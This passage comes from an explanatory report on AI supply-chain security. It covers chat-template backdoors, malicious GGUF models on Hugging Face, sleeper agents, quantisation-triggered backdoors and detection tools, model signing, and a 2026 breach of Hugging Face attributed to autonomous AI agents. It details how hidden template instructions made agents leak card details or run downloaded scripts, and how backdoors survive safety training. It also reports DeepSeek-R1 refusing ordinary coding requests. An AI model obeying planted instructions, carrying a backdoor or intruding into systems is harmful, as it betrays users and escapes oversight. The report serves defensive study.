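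The same safeguard has failed elsewhere. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generating models that let a hostile repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder flaw, in which Transformers saved a repository's code to the user's computer before asking for permission but didn't run it. Leaving the setting off is still worthwhile, but a company that loads strangers' models should load them on a machine that holds no credentials.

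### The chat template as a place to hide instructions

None of these protections deals with a chat template that only adds words to the prompt. Templates are usually written in a language called Jinja2, and they run on every request. In 2024 a researcher reported that one popular tool for running models let templates execute any code. A sandbox fixes that by isolating the template from the rest of the computer, but it can't stop the template from adding an extra instruction, because templates are meant to write the prompt.

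Many users get templates from people they don't know. The companies that train open-weight models tend to release them at full size, and volunteers then make compressed copies in GGUF format that fit on ordinary machines. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Anyone can download one of these files, edit the template without changing the weights, and upload the result.

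Fogel's team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, added fewer than ten lines to each template. The new lines checked whether the user's latest message contained a certain ordinary phrase. If it did, the template put the attacker's instruction at the top, ahead of the system prompt written by whoever was running the model. Otherwise, the template produced the same text as the original.

The experiment covered eighteen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or the tampered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the tampered template was used with the phrase. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him, one model confidently answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

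In the other conditions, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The tampered template can't have caused those changes, because without the phrase it gives the model the same text as the original. They must come from chance or from the phrase itself. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the tampering, as they would with a model poisoned in training.

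In another test, the models were instructed to include a link chosen by the attacker. They did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a web page's comments, and 67% when it was in code. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average across four inference engines, the programs that run a model. That comparison used three of the eighteen models, but the similarity is expected because every engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

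The attack's success varied more against agents. In 3,868 test runs on two standard sets of agent tasks, the researchers tried to make agents carry out an attacker's request alongside the user's. Of those runs, 967 combined the tampered template with its trigger phrase. On the first set, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with a Qwen model. The Qwen model often hit its text limit while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task. On the second set, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with Mistral and 34% with GPT-OSS, but GPT-OSS also picked the attacker's tool 17% of the time when nothing had been tampered with.

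Defences against prompt injection made almost no difference because they look for suspicious text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, while the template's instruction sits where the company's own instructions would be. One defence reduced Mistral's 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. In a smaller demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with a triggered template, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then finished the purchase normally.

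The weights work normally in all of these experiments. The models follow an instruction because it appears where they have learned to follow instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following makes the attack more reliable, but they acknowledge that their correlation doesn't prove this.

For the retailer, a tampered template could produce the same symptom as the bad support tickets. A few added lines could tell the sorting model to choose "no action needed" whenever a complaint mentions a certain supplier. The retailer might find suspicious labels in its training data, retrain from version 6, and still have the fault, because the new version would use the same tampered template. An attacker would need no access to the tickets, and the attack wouldn't depend on whether 250 documents were enough. But a template is readable text, so someone who thinks to open it can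 find the added lines in minutes.

### From a laboratory attack to a real one

In January 2026 nobody seemed to be tampering with the templates in GGUF files. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the software company Splunk collected the templates from roughly 156,000 of these files and narrowed them down to about 50 worth reading. Some differed from the version shown on the model's page, but only in style or to suit a particular engine. Hodgkinson called tampering a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

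Ten months later, someone was exploiting it. On 26 November, a researcher named Düzgün, who publishes as malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the fullest summary.

One account had published two "uncensored" models, which people seek out because they refuse fewer requests. Each had a Windows program appended to its GGUF file. Software that runs models stops reading where the weights end, so both models worked normally. On 26 November the account changed the templates, and the models began opening every reply with a command. Pasting it into the Windows command window would extract the program from the model file and start it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency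 when the computer was idle. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) stresses that just chatting with the model did no harm.

The second account's three models targeted coding agents. When a message contained a very common way of starting a question, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it out of sight. An agent with permission to run commands might have obeyed without asking anyone. malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

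Press reports usually put the number of downloads at 2,428 as of 27 November. 黃 gives 2,807 as of 29 November, when Hugging Face removed the models, so both figures can be right. The reports conflict on the dates of the first two uploads. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November, while ThreatRoundup gives 22 November, when the account created 14 repositories, most of them empty.

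The change on 26 November matters more than the disagreement. Anyone who downloaded one of the two uncensored models before then got the hidden program but not the template with instructions to run it. These two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller. Some of the downloads may have been automatic.

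### Why the counts are so far apart

Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. Security companies that scan Hugging Face often report far larger numbers of "unsafe" files, mostly because they count different things.

A commercial scanner typically marks a file as unsafe if the file can run code in a way the scanner's rules don't allow. This can include pickle files that call unusual but harmless functions, and researchers' demonstrations, which are common on Hugging Face because people test attacks there and hunt for rewards. In 2024 JFrog found about 100 models with hidden actions that ran on loading. It judged only 10 of them truly malicious, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Most of the rest demonstrated that the trick was possible.

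Counts of bad templates vary for the same reason. The makers of Canary, a template checker they have an interest in promoting, report 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty would run code on an unprotected engine, and four secretly change the model's output. Canary's makers don't claim that all 24 authors meant harm.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Models with hidden actions on loading | About 100, of which 10 malicious |
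| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | Malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF files | None |
| Canary | Templates with a dangerous construction, among more than 130,000 | 24 |
| malspark, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models, among 3.27 million repositories | 5 |
| JFrog, November 2026 | Hugging Face demo pages that led visitors to malware | At least 3,501 |

The headline in the last row can easily mislead. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes pages that advertised tools for the game Roblox and sent visitors through other sites to a password-stealing program. Hugging Face hosted them, but no model file was involved, and a company downloading a language model would never encounter them.

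malspark's figure is low partly because of what the scan covered. It looked at GGUF files and 572,184 chat templates, fewer than one for every five repositories, so the other millions mostly had nothing of this kind to find. It was also a snapshot. Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days before, and the fake Privacy Filter in May. An attacker who publishes on Monday and loses the account on Tuesday will rarely appear in such a count, although people may have downloaded the model in between.

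The average rate is a poor guide for a company choosing a model, because the risk depends on who uploaded the file. Unfamiliar accounts uploaded the malicious models of 2026 under famous or tempting names. A retailer that downloads a model from the company that trained it faces much less risk than one that takes the first search result for a compressed copy.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files to look for known malware, unsafe pickles and other dangerous formats. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded tampered models, the scans gave no warning, because a template is plain text containing ordinary code and the scanners weren't built to judge instructions written for a model. The team reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

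The uncensored models that malspark found also raised no alerts from antivirus programs or pickle scanners while they were online. In one of them, the Windows program was compressed, which hid the patterns that antivirus software recognises. Splunk's method would have missed both programs too, because they were at the end of the files and it read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file to save time.

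A scanner also can't detect malicious content that is added after the scan. The fake Privacy Filter's script fetched its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without changing the repository. The two uncensored models had harmless templates until 26 November. A company that checked the templates the day before would have approved them, then received the hostile ones if its systems automatically fetched the newest version.

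Specialised scanners are improving. malspark released a free tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and for data after the weights, and Pillar Security has one for templates. Pillar also sells this kind of protection, so it benefits from concern about the risk. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching for templates that check the user's words for a phrase and then add a system instruction, a combination that legitimate templates rarely need. They admit that an attacker who knows the rule could disguise the phrase in code or spread the logic over several places.

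These tools examine everything except the weights, so a model can pass all of them and still have a backdoor that somebody trained into the weights.

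## Can a backdoor in a model's weights be found before use?

If the retailer's sorting model arrives in safetensors format, with no loading code and a short chat template that a programmer has read, every scanner will correctly pass it because nothing in the file can run by itself. Whoever trained the model may still have planted a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners look for, from tampering with what its weights have learned.

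### Why passing every test says little

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. If it is a phrase of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible phrases. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take almost 4,000 years. Ordinary test documents are also unlikely to contain the trigger. A million documents of 1,000 random tokens each would have about one chance in 125,000 of including it.

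In practice, the odds of finding a trigger are better, because an inexact version can also activate the backdoor. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the hidden behaviour, and that in some models one token of it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If a single token is enough, a tester can try the whole vocabulary in under a minute.

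But a trigger can be something other than a phrase, such as a topic, a date, an author or a file's codebase, as AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks in which the trigger is several short strings scattered over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In the fine-tuning case, the retailer could test the download, find nothing wrong, and then switch on the backdoor by training the model on its own tickets.

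Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Every model already contains countless harmless rules of the same form, such as replying in Spanish when told to, and a general search for hidden rules would find all of them.

The retailer knows something about what an attacker would want, since its sorting model can only produce labels. It could take 50 ordinary complaints, insert the name of each of its 200 suppliers in turn, and check whether any supplier's complaints get different labels. The small model would have to process 10,000 short messages on the retailer's own server. The test would catch a rule that depends on a supplier's name but miss one that depends on an odd phrase known only to the attacker.

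### What cryptography proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any refused application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

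Ordinary training produces a classifier *h*. The attacker instead runs a procedure that produces another classifier, *h̃*, and a key. A second procedure uses the key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the weaker "black-box" version, the algorithm can only query the model, while in the "white-box" version it can also read all the weights.

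The black-box proof works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The altered model checks whether some digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it answers as the original would. Without the key, nobody can forge a signature, so nobody can find even one input on which the two models differ. The only assumption is that secure signatures exist, which internet security already depends on. Seeing some doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The attacker can also build the backdoor to survive further training.

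The white-box proofs cover two simple kinds of classifier, those built on random features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker trains on honest data with the prescribed method and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

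The black-box result is directly relevant to the large model that the retailer rents, because the retailer can only query it. The provider could put the signature check in its server code instead of hiding it in the weights, since customers can't see either. The white-box proofs don't extend to an LLM, which has many layers and learns from text. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually fail their white-box standard for undetectability, because tampered examples tend to leave statistical traces. Their theorems rule out a method that catches every backdoor, but not methods that catch common ones.

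A customer might be able to reduce the risk of a backdoor without detecting one. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company trained the model as instructed. This would cost the company considerably more than the training alone, and it doesn't help a customer who is paying for expertise and can't specify the method. Alternatively, the customer could add random noise to every input to disrupt the small changes an attacker makes to trigger the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

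### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. One of their models behaved normally when the prompt gave one year as the date and misbehaved when it gave the next. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so the model looked safe in evaluations but kept its backdoor.

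Later researchers had more success looking inside the same models. They used probes, which score a prompt by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes on the sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a prompt with the trigger outscored a prompt without it more than 99 times in 100. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting examples and didn't need the trigger. It also warns that the probes might fail on a different model family or against an attacker who trains against them.

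A probe detects when a model is about to misbehave, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor. When triggered prompts are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer sets the alarm to catch 99% of triggered prompts, and it also flags 1% of normal ones. With 1,000 conversations a day, the retailer would investigate about ten false alarms daily, perhaps for years, before a real one.

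Other backdoors leave different traces. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model change language. Probes for language still classified the activations as English through much of the model, although the switch had already begun. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the trigger was already known, and the internal features that detected it did not always control the triggered behaviour.

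### Cheap to plant

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. It took her ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* also reports that larger models were easier to compromise, as Hu and colleagues had found.

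In October the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a backdoored model running as a coding agent. It fine-tuned a public model of 7 billion parameters for under $50 and connected it to OpenAI's Codex, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The model handled ordinary requests normally, but when the trigger appeared, the agent ran a program that stole credentials from its working folder. The backdoor took up about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, mostly in the later layers. Setting those later-layer parameters to zero reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 100% to 77%, so finding where a backdoor is concentrated doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. The demonstration had no known victims. In November *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described a similar danger to coding agents from poisoned datasets and poisoned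 copies of models.

### A backdoor that compression switches on

People who run models on their own machines usually compress them first by rounding the weights (quantisation). Many values round to the same number, for example 0.31 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. An attacker can exploit this by training a model to misbehave and working out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the full-size model to behave well, keeping each weight within those limits. The full-size model passes its tests, but anyone who compresses it gets the malicious version.

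GGUF, the format volunteers use for most compressed copies, rounds weights in a more complicated way that had resisted such attacks. Egashira, Staab and colleagues got round this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) by using the rounding errors to set the limits on changes to the weights. They tested three LLMs and nine of the format's compression types. The gap between compressed and full-size models was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

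In this attack, the volunteer who makes the compressed copy can be honest, and a hash or signature on the copy would be valid. Because compression triggers the bad behaviour, ordinary testing of the compressed file reveals it. The retailer should therefore test the exact file it will put into service, rather than rely on published scores for the full-size model.

### What current detectors catch

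Microsoft's scanner, known as Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the fact that models poisoned through their training data tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner feeds the model the special markers from its chat template, collects the output, and picks out fragments that recur. It then inserts each fragment into ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input matter for the next token, concentrates on the fragment and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's normally varied answers collapse into a single response. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't train anything or assume what the backdoor does, but it needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through a provider's service.

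Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Across Hugging Face, even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag some 30,000 models. When the backdoor's effect was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it as one defence among several.

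Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), an independent group at the University of Bonn, had much less success with the same approach. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they searched for memorised poisoned training data in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

One detection method needs no memorised text. It trains a clean public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The copy learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger isn't among the prompts. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

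To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well its top ten picked out groups related to the hidden behaviour. The rankings scored about 0.34 on a sleeper agent and 0.7 to 0.8 on two models with a secret phrase that unlocks harmful answers. A random ranking would score 0.02 or less. They also tried training a backdoored model to evade the method, and found that it could do so only by weakening the backdoor.

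Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. If a real collection lacked such prompts, the list would contain little to reveal the trigger. The method also only ranks prompts, and every model has some at the top of the list, so a person has to judge whether they point to a backdoor.

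Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor's trigger is hard to recover even when the defender knows the attacker's goal. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves never recovered the trigger, because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead. A more elaborate search, which measures how strongly each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, recovered it 42% of the time.

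It was easier to tell that something was wrong with these models. Many random tokens had become jailbreaks, and scores on a test of truthfulness changed by −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to cheap fine-tuning, which a careful attacker might avoid. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, which learned their backdoor during the original training, scored the same as a clean model on general tests.

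| Method | Access needed | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Backdoors with a fixed response | Found 36 of 41; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Comparison with a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean model and a short training run | Phrases, tones of voice, political topics and others | Ranked related prompts far above chance; gives no verdict |
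| Search for the trigger (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights and the attacker's goal | Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests | Recovered 42% of triggers with the best method, 0% with two others |
| Probe | Activations while the model runs | Sleeper agents | AUROC above 99%, but only once the trigger appears |

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

In all these experiments somebody planted the backdoor and knew the right answer, but real cases are less clear. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times. With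 a plain instruction, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Each description received 250 answers, so the Tibetan prompt produced 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the plain rate. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 70 comparisons, so one or two such rises among 120 descriptions would not be surprising. The Tibetan prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, which the plain one did not, and that might have changed the code by itself.

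The pattern as a whole is harder to dismiss, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance is unlikely to explain effects for those three in particular. Another LLM graded the code, and its grades matched a person's on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the difference, but if a mention of Tibet in the code affected the grades, the grader could have created some of it.

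R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often worked out a full plan in its reasoning before declining in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They appear to result from training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Haselhorst and colleagues found signs of topic-based censorship inside another Chinese model, Qwen2.5.

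The insecure code is much weaker evidence of intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it, and suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with bad things, so it behaved worse in general when they appeared. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* cites other work in which harmful triggers degraded behaviour beyond their target. A simpler possibility is that training a model to refuse some requests leaves it with fewer good examples of how to answer them. A saboteur would also gain little from a flaw that appears in eight extra programs out of a hundred, in unpredictable places, when a fifth of the model's programs are flawed anyway. Someone who wanted deniability might accept that, so these numbers don't rule out sabotage.

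Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes models with a systematic ideological bias from models with a backdoor. R1's refusals fit the description of a bias, but the flawed code works like a backdoor in practice, whether or not anyone planned it. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed the same biases more strongly, so a company could inherit them without choosing R1.

CrowdStrike found the effect only because political subjects were an obvious place to look. It advises companies to test a coding model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not have shown the problem. A company that writes software for customers in Tibet could run its own tasks with and without the place name in otherwise identical prompts. Reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 answers for each wording, by the calculation the retailer used for its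 release test.

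## How should a third-party model be reviewed and recorded?

Testing a downloaded model on the retailer's own work is only part of the review, because no detector can prove that a model is clean. The retailer also has to consider who published the model, exactly which files it received, and what happens if someone later finds a fault. Many developers skip even checks that take only minutes.

### What developers do with flagged models

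*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces how models with known warnings spread into other people's software. The study started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that had a warning in January 2026 from Protect AI, a security company whose scan results Hugging Face displays. A search of public GitHub code for each model's exact name found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories.

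The scanner flags files that can run code on loading, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model runs, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated software tests. The most mentioned model outside testing classifies text by sentiment. It has more than 655,000 downloads and a warning that its pickle file can run code. Developers have fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and only four of those have moved to safetensors.

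The researchers then examined 1,156 Python files, excluding test code. They turned each file into a graph showing where the model's name went and which conditions controlled it, and used software to find the most common patterns. None of the 195 patterns included a check of the model's origin or a hash comparison. When the code tested something before loading a model, it was usually a practical matter, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

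This method could miss a check that only a few projects make, or one in a deployment script outside the Python files. Finding a model's name in code also doesn't show that anyone ran it. Nguyen and colleagues identified 554 places where a project loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its warning, and judged 553 of them unsafe. That count probably overstates the current danger, because they included code that left out PyTorch's safety setting, which newer versions turn on by default. But 48 places explicitly allowed the publisher's code to run, and a safer default doesn't override an explicit setting.

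Part of the problem is that warnings about a model appear only on its page. Python and JavaScript developers have tools that alert them when a project uses a package with a known flaw, but the researchers found no mature equivalent for models.

### Reviewing the sorting model

Suppose the retailer wants a newer open-weight model as the base for its sorting model, and this time reviews it before use. Staff start at the website of the company that trained the model and follow its link to Hugging Face. Searching Hugging Face for the model is riskier, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

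Next, staff choose an exact version. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents. Code that loads a model by name alone normally gets the newest version, which may differ from the one reviewed. If the code includes the identifier, it loads the reviewed files or returns an error. A label such as "main" isn't enough, because the publisher can point it to a different version.

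The retailer picks safetensors weights, keeps permission to run the publisher's code turned off, runs the scanners, and has a programmer read the chat template. The record should include the date and the scanner's version.

Staff then load the model on a machine that has no credentials, customer data or network connection. Allowing connections only to Hugging Face would not be strict enough, because the malware that JFrog found in November sent stolen secrets to a Hugging Face repository. A model already on the disk can run without a network, so any attempt to connect is a reason to stop.

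If nothing suspicious happens, the model sorts past complaints that staff have already labelled, along with copies in which the suppliers' names have been changed. The retailer should set the pass mark beforehand and test the exact compressed file it will use. If the model passes, the retailer saves it in its own storage with a hash for each file. The live servers load it from there, so a later change on Hugging Face can't affect them.

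The last step is to name someone who will watch for warnings about the model and the software that loads it. That person should also install updates routinely, because the Transformers flaw showed that waiting for warnings is too slow. They also need the authority to take the model out of service and a previous version to return to.

### When an account name changes hands

A model that was safe when reviewed can become dangerous without its publisher doing anything malicious. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old account name and upload a model under the old model name. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the new account holder's files.

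If a publisher closes its account, users may get some warning, because downloads fail until somebody takes over the name. An application that breaks and then recovers without anyone fixing it is worth investigating. But a publisher that has merged with another company may move its models to a new account before closing the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name, so downloads keep working. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users download the attacker's model instead of the real one, without any interruption.

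Saraf and Balassiano found that the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's clouds both offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one abandoned account name from each catalogue and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained control of the environment running it. On Google's cloud, that environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud account.

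After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They work for a company that sells cloud security, and they describe demonstrations rather than criminal attacks, but they found the weakness in catalogues that customers had good reason to trust. Requesting an exact version defeats the attack, because the attacker's new repository won't contain that version and the download will fail.

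### What a publisher's signature shows

The hashes recorded at the review can't show that the first copy was genuine, but a publisher's signature can. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher's software lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the files with the list. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to change or repackage their models.

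A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. An impostor can sign a fake model with their own key, so the retailer has to decide whose signature it expects. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Google (2025), which helped develop the method, says signing protects users only if attackers haven't compromised the systems that trained the model.

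The signature also protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only part of a release, such as the weights, while people keep editing the templates and settings. Its attack worked through those unsigned files. Signing the whole folder and checking it when the model runs would have stopped it, but the paper describes this as rare on open model hubs.

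A private key can leak just as an API key can. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces it with a certificate that is tied to the identity of a person or a training program and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that each signature also goes into a public log. A company that watches the log can spot a model that a rogue employee signed in its name.

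NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, whose employee co-wrote the OpenSSF announcement, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard. However, most models the retailer might consider will probably be unsigned. In that case, the retailer can sign its own approved copy and have its servers refuse anything else.

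### Compressed copies break the chain

A publisher's signature on a model may not help people who run compressed copies, because a volunteer usually makes the copy after the publisher has signed the original. The volunteer could sign the copy too, but that would show only who made it, not that it matches the original. Checking the match requires repeating the compression and comparing the two compressed files byte for byte.

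Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for details such as the compiler settings. Publishers could have listed these details on the model's page but didn't.

In a small trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs and tried to rebuild the compressed model files from the published information. They failed to reproduce any of the popular 4-bit versions. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the amount of compression applied to each part. With those, they reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another.

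Most of the gap therefore comes from poor record-keeping, which would take little effort to fix. One compiler setting made every test machine produce the same file with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default. Rebuilding the file wouldn't catch a backdoor that compression activates, because the compression itself is done correctly. The retailer can avoid missing records by compressing the official weights itself and recording the settings.

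### If the hub itself is breached

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited a loader that ran the dataset's own code and a flaw in how the site handled a template in the dataset's settings. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the whole attack to autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had been involved, as Fortune (2026) reports.

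Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said it had verified that its published software was clean. That is reassuring, but the breached company ran the investigation itself, and customers can't repeat it. The account also changed as the investigation went on. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, later edits corrected the length of the attack and Hugging Face's description of the affected datasets.

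A retailer that recorded hashes at its review can compare them with the current files on Hugging Face in minutes. A company downloading the model for the first time has no earlier hashes to compare, and it can't rely on one displayed on Hugging Face, because an intruder who replaced the model may also have replaced the hash. A publisher's signature would help, because even someone who controlled every Hugging Face server couldn't sign a substitute model without the publisher's key. The company should get the publisher's identity from somewhere other than Hugging Face, such as the publisher's own website.

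The intruder could still put back an older, properly signed version with a known fault, which is another reason to pin the version as well as check the signature. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens. A thief with a token that can upload files could publish under its owner's name, so the retailer's download server should use a read-only token.

### An AI bill of materials for the assistant

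After the review, the retailer needs a record that other people and programs can search. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) provides this record for the whole application. A short AI-BOM for the support assistant might contain the following entries, with invented values.

| Component | Version | Source | What the retailer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting model | Version 9, with a hash for each file | The base model, fine-tuned on approved tickets | Whether the base model has a backdoor |
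| Base model | Repository identifier and hashes | The developer's Hugging Face account | Most of its training data |
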